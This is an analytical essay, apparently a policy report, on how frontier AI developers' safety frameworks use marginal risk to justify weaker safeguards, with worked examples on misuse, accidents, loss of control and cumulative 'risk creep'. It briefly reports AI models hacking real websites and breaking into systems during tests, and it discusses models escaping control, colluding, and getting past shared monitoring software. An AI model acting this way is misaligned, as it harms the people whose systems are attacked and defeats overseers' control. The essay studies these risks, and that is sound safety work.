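| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research into much stronger security, logging and analysis of all critical AI development, tests of Claude's tendencies, and outside review | Make strong arguments about users backed by leading states, about the company's own insiders and about AI systems with dangerous goals |

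Anthropic expects to continually meet its own recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage, though it doesn't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for new weapons or automated research. The gap between the two columns is therefore widest at the most advanced levels of ability, where a failure could do the most damage. This is clearest in security, where Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need about level 4 for both new weapons and automated research but does not commit to reaching it alone. Google DeepMind similarly allows itself to fall short of the level 4 it recommends for automated research.

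Anthropic lists the plans it expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does" in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it publicly grades its own progress. Many of these plans are goals rather than promises. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

The protections against known chemical and biological weapons are firmer. Anthropic says it will keep measures that are equally or more robust over time, and it no longer lists a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower them. In this respect the current policy is stricter than the 2024 footnote. Anthropic has to disclose any noteworthy change to a safeguard described in one of its reports, but generally in a later report. It also promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk.

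A competitor's release does not change Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. Since revising the threshold in May 2026, Anthropic has asked what a team could do with the model that would require recruiting a world-leading specialist if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

### The commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic lists three commitments related to competitors in an appendix to the policy:

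| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
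| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

These provisions require Anthropic to do more than it otherwise promises if its rivals are careful or far behind, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause lets the company do less than it promised if a rival is careless.

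The two commitments to delay leave out the most worrying case. Suppose Anthropic and a rival with weak safeguards reach the same dangerous level of ability together. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If three competitors each had an independent 80% chance of giving strong evidence of safety, all three would do so only about half the time (0.8³ is 51%).

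The first commitment also ends when a rival catches up. If Anthropic had a four-month lead and needed six months to make its model safe, it would have to wait at most four months, and less if it stopped considering the shrinking lead significant. It could then continue without finishing the safety work. This follows from the collective-action argument, since Anthropic thinks a pause achieves little once others can do the same harm.

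When Anthropic is unsure whether its rivals are behind or whether they are careful, it can go ahead, because it lacks the evidence that would oblige it to delay. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, uncertainty is a reason to keep the safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. It hopes that developers will invest in showing outsiders how safe they are, as it intends to do itself, but until they do, the second commitment is unlikely to bind it.

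"Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research, so Anthropic has not committed to delaying a model that could help develop new biological weapons but could not automate AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, automation had plausibly contributed much to the increase, and further acceleration seemed likely.

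In July 2026, Anthropic specified that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress would not meet this second test, even if it estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI's help. It gave this reason: the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not show. The change narrows the conditions under which the commitments to delay apply. Anthropic has no obligation to pause in other cases, but version 3.1 made explicit that it may, and the company says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

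### Two measures of risk in each report

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. For each threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, then explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If a model poses a significant absolute risk, Anthropic must acknowledge it, even when it thinks the model adds little to what other companies' models already make possible.

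Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, measures marginal risk against other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. The policy defines absolute risk differently, as the risk from a particular threat that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards.

The measures differ in the invented example from the first section, where attackers who use a rival's poorly protected model succeed 50% of the time. Attackers can choose whichever model helps them most.

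| Success rate or increase | New model's safeguards on | New model's safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| If every developer had the new model and the same safeguards | 15% | 52% |
| With the rival's model also available | 50% | 52% |
| Increase caused by the new model, given the rival's | 0 points | 2 points |

A company that reported only the last row could remove its safeguards and describe the effect as two points. The first row, which is absolute risk in Anthropic's sense, would rise by 37 points, making the danger obvious. Reporting absolute risk also addresses a problem with Meta's old test, under which two developers could each release a dangerous model because the other was going to. Both would have to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, so neither could make its risk look low by citing the other's plans.

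But the first row does not describe actual conditions, so the developer, with its safeguards on, could truthfully report an absolute risk of 15% while attackers were succeeding 50% of the time with the rival's model. "Low absolute risk" in an Anthropic report is therefore a judgement that risk would be low if others copied Anthropic's practices, and total risk could still be high.

### Who has to approve the use of marginal risk

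Further duties apply if Anthropic finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It then has to cover four more subjects in the report:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
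- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its contacts with policymakers and other developers

The last of these keeps part of the 2024 promise to press for regulation, though Anthropic now only has to report the steps it took. It matters because Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A rival's risk may be unavoidable for Anthropic acting alone but avoidable through a law or an agreement. If a company had done nothing to bring about either, it would have little basis for calling the risk unavoidable.

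Normally, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

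This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, which does not require the board's approval in advance. The trustees also have less to gain than the executives from a profitable release. But Anthropic does not define "major", and a decision that rests partly on marginal risk could require the extra disclosures without needing approval from the board and the trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who could otherwise approve the report without anyone else, makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy and so would help decide whether that approval is needed.

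The approval rule also applies to the Risk Report. Anthropic can release a new model between reports, but if that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. Anthropic does not say whether the board and the trust would have to approve that analysis if it relied on marginal risk.

Using marginal risk does not trigger an outside review either. Anthropic requires one only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for it. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request these reviews and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

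### What the first two reports relied on

In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage and known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that continuing to develop and deploy its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and doing so kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

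Anthropic's stated case for continuing was thus that the risks were low, and it did not argue that rivals were worse. The report's structure supports this reading. It has sections on the benefits of Anthropic's work and on whether the company speeds up AI development, but none devoted to comparing its models and safeguards with competitors'. The policy would have required that comparison if Anthropic had found high absolute risk and relied on marginal risk. However, the summary gives each threat a single rating without saying whether it is marginal or absolute, so marginal risk could have influenced a rating without appearing in the conclusion.

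None of the special rules on marginal risk applied because the ratings were low, so it matters a lot whether the ratings were right. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. It found significant problems with the rigour of the overall argument. METR was criticising the reasoning, so the conclusion could still be correct.

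Anthropic later corrected one of its February ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. The February report had not considered those platforms. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short, but it said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind existed. It now rates the February risk as low instead of very low. The revised rating would still not have triggered the rules on marginal risk. Anthropic showed some willingness to report against its own interest by publishing the correction.

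The second report came out in August 2026 and covered Anthropic's models as of mid-July. It raised the rating for the risk of misalignment, in which AI systems act against human intentions, from very low to low. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of "Model 2", the stronger internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. Anthropic had no plans to release the model.

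Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on his blog, welcomes Anthropic's decision to discuss both absolute and marginal risk. He also goes through Anthropic's argument for its misalignment rating, which is that its models probably cannot do much harm without someone noticing, that the misbehaviour it knows about has low expected harm, and that it would probably catch most other dangerous behaviour in time. This reasoning led to a rating of very low, which Anthropic raised to low because of its uncertainty. None of these steps depends on what a rival's model can do.

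Mowshowitz doubts several of them. He objects that Anthropic relies on noticing misbehaviour in its records, yet it had failed to notice that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing. On three of those occasions a model hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. The omission matters for comparisons with rivals because several companies are reaching dangerous abilities in cybersecurity at about the same time. If Anthropic relaxed its cyber safeguards because a competitor's were weaker, it is unclear whether the special rules on marginal risk would apply.

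The trust did not request an outside review of the August report, and Mowshowitz recommends that it do so next time. An outside review would be especially useful if Anthropic ever relied on marginal risk, because the reviewer could question the comparison with competitors as well as the ratings of Anthropic's own models.

### Candour, incentives and imitation

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) values Anthropic's honesty about the constraints it works under but fears that other companies will follow it in weakening their commitments. Both points are reasonable. A company that admits it will not stop alone gives governments better information than one that makes a promise it would break. And GovAI points out that such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so a weaker framework could eventually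 weaken the law too.

Other developers could copy the permissive part of the policy more easily than the demanding parts. A competitor could announce that it will not pause alone, citing Anthropic, without publishing long Risk Reports, giving independent trustees a vote or committing to delay when it is ahead. Anthropic's argument that it needs to stay at the frontier would then help justify the behaviour it worries about in others.

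The new structure also gives Anthropic an incentive to underestimate both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic avoids the extra disclosures and further approval if it finds that absolute risk is low. If it finds a high absolute risk, it can still go ahead by arguing that the marginal risk is small and that the benefits justify it. Publishing both figures makes an underestimate of marginal risk easier to spot, because readers can see a high absolute risk next to a small marginal one and ask how Anthropic made the comparison. It does less to expose an underestimate of absolute risk. METR's review helped with that, but Anthropic has no obligation to commission another for every report.

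Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In July 2026, the AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, called for the company to restore its commitment to pause. Restoring the old wording would make pausing the clear default again, so Anthropic would need a reason to continue without adequate safeguards. The promise still wouldn't be binding, because Anthropic could revise it again. Unless Anthropic also removed the 2024 footnote, it could again cite a rival's carelessness to justify lower safeguards. A restored promise would be more reliable if Anthropic needed the trust's approval to change it. The board now approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust.

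## When one company's weaker safeguards raise total risk

Policies that let a company relax its safeguards because of a rival depend on the claim that doing so adds little to total risk. Williams and colleagues make checking this claim the third step of the comparison, after the company assesses the rival's model and its safeguards. The company has to decide how large an increase in total risk would be meaningful, then work out which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much, while staying below that level.

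Judging a rival's model and safeguards correctly is hard, and the risk from repeated decisions can add up. But even if the company judges them correctly and makes only one such decision, the claim may still be false, depending on how the harm comes about. A terrorist picks a model because it will help him, but someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot was not looking for a dangerous model, and a model that escapes its developer's control may cause harm without a user.

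### Deliberate misuse

For misuse, the claim assumes that an attacker who cannot use one model simply uses another. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this to be true of two equally capable models, and say there may be more:

- Attackers know about the rival's poorly protected model.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

Williams and colleagues question whether attackers know about the rival's model, because information about its dangerous abilities may not be public. Attackers might choose a famous model over a more helpful one they have never heard of. Williams and colleagues expect switching between models to be easy in most cases, but some models need expensive hardware or are awkward to set up, and moving from a closed model to an open one may be especially hard. They think attackers would probably gain something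 from using both models.

An invented example shows what happens when the first two conditions are only partly true. Of 1,000 people who want to misuse a company's model, 70% know about the rival's, and 80% of those would switch to it. So 560 people (0.7 × 0.8 = 56%) can already get the help they want from the rival's model. If the company weakened its safeguards, the other 440 would be able to get help too.

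In the first section's invented example, attackers succeeded 15% of the time with the new model's safeguards on, 52% with them off, and 50% with the rival's model. If all would-be misusers switch to the rival's model, removing the safeguards adds 2 points. If only 56% switch, the other 44% go from 15% to 52%, a gain of 37 points, and the average gain is 0.56 × 2 + 0.44 × 37, or about 17 points. The average stays below that section's five-point limit only if more than 91% of would-be misusers know about the rival's model and switch to it.

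A defender of the claim could answer that those who fail to find another model are probably less capable, so the 44% may account for much less than 44% of the harm. This is a fair point about state hackers, who can find and run almost any model. It is less convincing where a model is dangerous because it makes up for a lack of skill. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, is about help for novices, who are the most likely to struggle with an unfamiliar open model.

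*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, makes a similar distinction between opportunistic and sophisticated misusers. In the model, default safeguards can reduce harm even though experts can remove them, because they deter some of the opportunists. They are worth having only when this benefit, plus any advantage from making the release less irreversible, outweighs the hindrance to defenders and the other benefits lost.

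The model also accounts for how quickly attackers switch, which is more realistic than considering only whether they switch. A safeguard that delays an attacker by three months is useful if defenders can do something in that time. In one of the model's examples, attackers find a substitute at a rate of four a year and defenders deploy their protections at a rate of one every two years. The chance that defenders deploy within a year and before attackers find a substitute is then only about 11%. With numbers like these, the claim looks stronger because the delay usually achieves nothing.

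Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that attackers could produce several kinds of harmful material at much higher rates by combining models than by using any one alone. So weaker safeguards could also help the 560 people who already use the rival's model. If using both models raised their success rate to 60%, the average gain in the example would be about 22 points instead of 17.

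However, combined use also weakens the case for refusals. If an attacker can get the innocent-looking parts of a task from a well-protected model and the rest from a rival's weakly protected model, the first model's refusals prevent less harm than its developer thought, and relaxing them would add less risk. Monitoring may matter more against this kind of attacker, because a developer who looks at a whole series of requests has some chance of noticing their purpose.

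### What misusers have done

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports on people they have caught misusing their models. The reports contain some evidence on each of the three conditions, although the companies did not design them as tests of those conditions.

Some criminals know they have a choice of AI tools. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propagandists, found a maturing underground market for AI tools that help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. Sellers advertise them on forums in much the same language as legitimate AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators of Chinese-language accounts who used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. But criminals who know about alternatives may not know which is least protected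 or most helpful for a particular crime.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the best example of a refusal that failed to stop a campaign. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also described a wider effort that used hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

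This supports the claim that determined groups find another way. It doesn't show that another model replaced ChatGPT in planning the campaign, since an organisation with hundreds of staff could have planned it without AI. The user came back to ChatGPT for the editing even though the wider operation had other models, which suggests he found ChatGPT better or more convenient for at least some of the work.

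Two other operations apparently preferred ChatGPT from the start. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used it to write posts and make images criticising American data centres, technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so they had to hide their location, although they could have used Chinese open models without doing so. OpenAI found this ironic and said it could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. Their behaviour is evidence against the idea that misusers automatically go to the least protected model. But ChatGPT did much of what they asked, so their behaviour is only weak evidence of what they would have done if it had refused everything.

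Criminals and spies also work hard to use commercial models. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), they use tools that register accounts automatically, get past identity checks and pool accounts so that a ban on one matters less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a trade in stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

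The risks these people take for access to a monitored model suggest that they find it more useful than other models, but they may have other reasons. Stolen keys can be resold, they make someone else pay for the computing, and they make the activity appear to come from the legitimate customer. Free trials also save money. An attacker might therefore prefer a stolen key to an open model even if the two models were equally good.

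One case in Anthropic's report is harder to explain that way. A Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and it tried more than a dozen routes without success. The group evidently expected that model to be worth more than the ones it could already use. If the unreleased model was more capable than any rival's, the case falls outside the three conditions, which assume that the models are equally capable. Still, it shows that at least some attackers care a great deal about which model they have.

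The reports most clearly support Williams and colleagues' doubt about combined use. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several models. For instance, a propaganda operation probably based in Russia had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Anthropic describes a hacker whose software checked findings from different AI models. OpenAI's report also shows why refusals are a limited defence against this. When ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which he probably assembled elsewhere.

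None of these cases involves a biological weapon, and someone planning a biological attack may behave differently from a propagandist or a thief. Such a person might be more willing to spend months on an unfamiliar model, but also more afraid of asking around for one.

### Accidents

In an accident, a model causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. Williams and colleagues mention dangerous health advice, responses that assist a suicide attempt, and "AI psychosis", in which conversations with a chatbot seem to bring on or worsen delusions. People in these cases use whichever chatbot they already have rather than searching for the least protected one, so the harm depends on how many people use each chatbot and how often it causes an accident.

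Here is an invented example with one large, careful company and one small, careless rival:

| | Users | Incidents per million users | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 10 million | 5 | 50 |
| Company, with its present safeguards | 90 million | 1 | 90 |
| Total | 100 million | | 140 |
| Company, after matching the rival | 90 million | 5 | 450 |
| New total | 100 million | | 500 |

The company raises the total from 140 incidents to 500 by matching its rival's incident rate. The increase of 360 is the company's 90 million users multiplied by four extra incidents per million, and it would be the same if the rival had no users or 500 million. Comparing the company with its rival therefore doesn't show how many incidents the company would add, and it may make a bad rate seem normal.

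Strict safeguards can annoy users and drive them to the careless rival, but this does not justify weakening the safeguards to match. Even if all 90 million users left, 100 million people would be using the rival's model at five incidents per million, for a total of 500 incidents. The total would be the same if the company had matched the rival and kept its users. If any users stayed with the stricter company, the total would be lower.

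The objection does support a smaller change in some cases. Suppose the strict safeguards drive away 40 million people. The company's remaining 50 million users have 50 incidents and the rival's 50 million have 250, for a total of 300. If the company could keep everyone by accepting two incidents per million, its 90 million users would have 180 incidents and the rival's 10 million would have 50, for a total of 230. So a company has a good reason to make its safeguards less irritating, and might accept slightly more incidents among its own users to do so. To rely on this argument, it would need to know how many users the safeguards drive away and where they go.

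OpenAI's competitor clause covers only a few severe dangers, so OpenAI could not use it to weaken protections for users in a mental health crisis. The mental health example is more useful as a test of the general claim, and of any proposal to extend the practice to everyday harms. But accidents also happen in the areas the clause covers. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into real organisations' systems during tests without anyone asking them to. If models also do this in ordinary use, break-ins will increase as more people and companies run the models, whatever a competitor's models do.

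Williams and colleagues suggest that structural risks might also grow with each further deployment. These are harms from AI changing institutions and incentives, such as an industry gradually handing over decisions it no longer understands. They are harder to count than accidents, so it would be difficult to say how much one company adds, but that doesn't justify assuming it adds nothing.

### Loss of control

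Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions in a way the developer cannot stop, for example by copying itself to outside computers. Williams and colleagues consider the claim even less plausible for loss of control than for misuse, because a model that might escape does not become safer when another company's model might escape too.

Suppose a rival's model has weak safeguards and a 1% chance of escaping in a given year, and the company's own model would have the same chance if the company weakened its safeguards to match. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, nearly double the risk from the rival's model alone. If the company's original safeguards had kept its own model's chance at 0.1%, the total would have been about 1.1%.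 Weakening them therefore adds about 0.89 percentage points to the total risk, almost all of the 0.9 points it adds to the risk from the company's own model.

The chances may not be independent. Both companies might use the same flawed training method or the same piece of insecure software, in which case whatever causes one model to escape could also cause the other to. The next table keeps each model's chance at 1% and changes only how much of it comes from a shared cause:

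| Causes of failure | At least one model escapes | Both escape |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Half of each model's risk comes from a shared cause | 1.50% | 0.50% |
| Entirely shared | 1% | 1% |

Shared causes of failure make the claim more accurate in one sense. If the two models always fail together, the company's weaker safeguards do not raise the chance of at least one escape above the 1% that the rival's model already poses, but they do turn a 1% chance of one escape into a 1% chance of two. The claim still holds if one escape would already be as bad as possible, because a second would add no harm, but it fails if people could contain one escaped model and might struggle with two.

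Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might reinforce each other's harmful behaviour by accident or deliberately exchange code and strategies, which could produce combined systems that are harder to control. This is conjecture, but it gives reason to doubt that one model's escape adds little risk just because a rival's might escape anyway.

Shared weaknesses can also attract attackers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker who can strike either a single target or a component that many financial AI agents depend on. An attack on the shared component harms every agent at once, so the potential damage grows with the number of agents. However, the component may be harder to attack, and the attacker may be more likely to face consequences. The analysis is theoretical and concerns sabotage in finance, but frontier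 developers could face a similar risk if, for example, they relied on the same monitoring software. A person or AI model that found a flaw in that software could get past several companies' defences.

A developer that wanted to rely on shared causes would have to show that its model would escape only when the rival's did. Such evidence is probably scarce, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers' measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and usually amounted to descriptions of open research. Google DeepMind leaves rivals' models out of its assessment of loss of control. OpenAI's clause makes no such exception for models that speed up AI research, although a developer might well lose control of a model that can improve AI systems without much supervision.

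### When the claim holds, and what would test it

The claim is most likely to be true of deliberate misuse when a rival has published the weights of a well-known model that is easy to run and at least as helpful at every stage of the crime. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly says that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces what is already "cheap and accessible elsewhere." It also warns that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because later modifications may make the model more dangerous.

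A company can also assess a rival's model most easily when its weights are open, but attackers may find that kind of model the hardest to switch to. The company could therefore be quite certain that a rival's open-weight model is dangerous and poorly protected, yet have little idea how many people who want to misuse its own model would manage to use the rival's instead.

A company with weaker safeguards adds little to the risk of accidents only if it has few users or those safeguards hardly change the rate of incidents. A start-up with 100,000 users and safeguards as weak as the careless rival's in the example would add less than one incident. This is because it has few users, and the increase would be just as small if every rival were careful.

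To test the claim for misuse, a company would need to know what share of people give up after its model refuses them or it bans their accounts, what share move to another model, how long the move takes and whether they then succeed. A developer usually can't see any of this. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead when the user came back and said so.

Developers could learn more by comparing their records. OpenAI once linked a propaganda operation that Anthropic had exposed to a group OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and it credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the discovery. If companies routinely matched banned users this way, they could estimate how many reappear elsewhere. They would still miss users who moved to an open model on their own computers, and the claim depends most on that kind of switching.

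A large number of cases from one company does not solve this problem. Anthropic has published an analysis of 13,873 observations of malicious activity, which can show a lot about what people do with Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, points out that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. Anthropic also says that its September 2026 report covers its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. A switching rate calculated from such reports would leave out both the people who gave up and those who successfully moved to other models.

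An experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, along with a model that refuses to help, and let them look for another model that will. The researchers could measure how many volunteers find one and how long it takes, then compare the results for people who have one unrestricted model available with those for people who have two. Volunteers with a fixed time and no fear of arrest may not behave like criminals, but the results would be better than assuming that everyone switches models.

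Even with good data on switching, a company would need more information to estimate total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) says that someone deciding whether to release a model would want to know its likely effect on all cyber risk worldwide. But the modellers often had to narrow their attack scenarios to make the estimates more accurate, and covering much more of the risk at the same accuracy would take many more scenarios. They also say that as safeguards improve, it will become more important to model whether attackers can get past them. A company that wanted to prove it could safely relax its protections would need to model this for its rival's system as well as its own.

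## How repeated comparisons can raise total risk step by step

Total risk can rise a lot when a company and its competitors repeatedly relax their safeguards, even if they judge their rivals correctly and each decision adds very little risk. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the next comparison leaves out the risk that earlier releases added.

### The arithmetic of small increases

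Suppose that developers may release a model only if it is at most 5% riskier than the riskiest model already available. (The 5% is invented.) If every release uses the whole allowance, the risk after n releases is 1.05ⁿ times the starting level:

| Releases | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% higher | 1.05 times |
| 5 | 5% higher | 1.28 times |
| 8 | 5% higher | 1.48 times |
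| 9 | 5% higher | 1.55 times |
| 17 | 5% higher | 2.29 times |

After 17 releases, the riskiest model is about 2.3 times as risky as the one the industry started with, even though no developer has broken the rule. A fixed limit of 1.5 times the starting level would have stopped the ninth release. If five developers each released three such models a year, they would reach 17 releases in under 14 months.

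The same thing can happen with the five-point limit in the first section's invented example, where attackers succeed 10% of the time with the internet alone and 52% of the time with the newest model. Nine equal steps of less than five points each would cover that increase, so a company that compared each model only with the one before it would never see a meaningful increase. The second step would already exceed the limit if the company measured it against the internet alone.

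*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can get a large increase in risk past such a rule without slowing down, by splitting it into smaller releases. A model 20% riskier than anything available would break the 5% rule, but four successive releases, each a little under 5% riskier than the last, would reach the same level of risk without breaking it. The post also objects that the number of developers multiplies the rate of increase. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, total risk rises by about 10% a month. Compounded over a year, it would more than triple, while a company that looked only at its own twelve steps would see an increase of about 13%.

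Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in how evaluators word prompts and set up tests can change the results a lot, which makes it hard to compare models with each other or over time. Suppose evaluators cannot detect an increase in risk of less than 10%. If seventeen releases in a row each added 8%, each would look no riskier than the one before, but the risk would end up at 3.7 times its starting level. If the evaluators compared each model with the starting level instead, they would detect the increase by the second release, when it reaches about 17%.

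Increases can also add up across dangers. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly treat the acceptability of each risk separately, and often do not specify how to combine the risks. A new model could therefore be slightly riskier in biology, cybersecurity and its tendency to escape control, and still pass all three assessments.

Risk may grow more slowly than in the table, or not at all. Many releases are no riskier than the riskiest model already available, so they use none of the allowance. If the average increase were 1%, 17 releases would raise the risk by only 18%. Defences may also improve as software companies fix flaws and DNA suppliers screen their orders better. If defenders cut the risk by 2% after each 5% increase, the risk after 17 releases would be about 1.6 times its starting level. If they cut it by 5% each time, it would end slightly below where it started.

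The table therefore shows what such a rule would permit and is not a forecast. The baseline has moved in practice, for instance from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 in the year between gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer. But a stronger baseline shows only that the available models have improved. Determining whether total risk has also risen would require measuring it against a fixed point, with defences included.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

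A rule like the invented one uses what *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a post-AI baseline, rather than a pre-AI baseline fixed at about 2023. Williams and colleagues very probably cite the same paper under another title, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, by Alaga and Chen (2025). Both titles belong to papers on the choice of baseline, written for the machine-learning conference ICML. Both papers are also linked to 2023: *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* uses that year as its example, and Williams and colleagues cite *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* for the idea of comparing a model with those of 2023.

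Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They do not ask developers to give up post-AI baselines.

Stating the baseline would take a developer almost no effort and would help outsiders a good deal. If 17 developers in a row reported that their model was 5% riskier than the riskiest one available, anyone could multiply the figures and find that the risk had more than doubled. Outsiders couldn't calculate the total increase if the developers reported only that they had found "no meaningful increase".

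The last recommendation is much harder to carry out. A single developer controls only part of the combined risk, and by the time the total is too high, some of the models contributing to it may be open-weight models that nobody can withdraw. A developer could prepare by building stronger safeguards before it needs them. It would also have to decide in advance what level of combined risk is too high. That requires an estimate of total risk, and developers started using marginal risk partly to avoid making one.

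The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep" when each model in a series adds too little risk to cross a threshold for "net new" risk, but the models together add a lot. The Forum represents companies that use such comparisons, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. It considers the choice between fixed and moving baselines an open question and thinks shared practices across the industry would help.

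*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* goes further, warning that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. The hypothetical 5% rule allows this because each 5% applies to a level that already includes earlier increases. If the rule instead allowed a fixed number of percentage points, the permitted risk would grow linearly, but still with no limit short of certain disaster.

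### Slow increases and sudden races

Standards can also fall quickly. Williams and colleagues distinguish a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which small increases in risk build up unnoticed, from a "race to the bottom", in which one careless developer causes many others to lower their safeguards at about the same time. The other developers do this because they fear a competitive disadvantage and their policies let them use the careless developer as the baseline.

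Suppose five companies each block 90% of harmful requests, and one of them suddenly cuts this to 20%. The other four can all follow at the same time, because they compare themselves with the same company. If each drops to 25%, the share of harmful requests they let through rises from 10% to 75%. An increase of that size would take more than forty steps if each step raised the share by 5% of its previous level.

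Unlike a race, a slow increase in total risk can happen without any developer defecting. All the developers in the 5% example could be careful and honest, and each could correctly report that its own release made little difference. Firmer rules against reckless companies would therefore do little to prevent a slow increase.

People are also more likely to notice a race. If several companies weakened their safeguards within a few weeks, customers and politicians would probably object, and a government might have time to intervene. Williams and colleagues expect the public to react more slowly when risk rises gradually, though researchers or journalists might still notice the trend, particularly after a visible incident. They think a slow increase is most plausible when no regulator or other body monitors total risk.

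There is little evidence of either a race or a slow increase in risk. OpenAI did not announce that it was relaxing anything for Astra, and it was adding safeguards, so it at least was not joining a race. A slow increase is harder to rule out because it could happen without an announcement.

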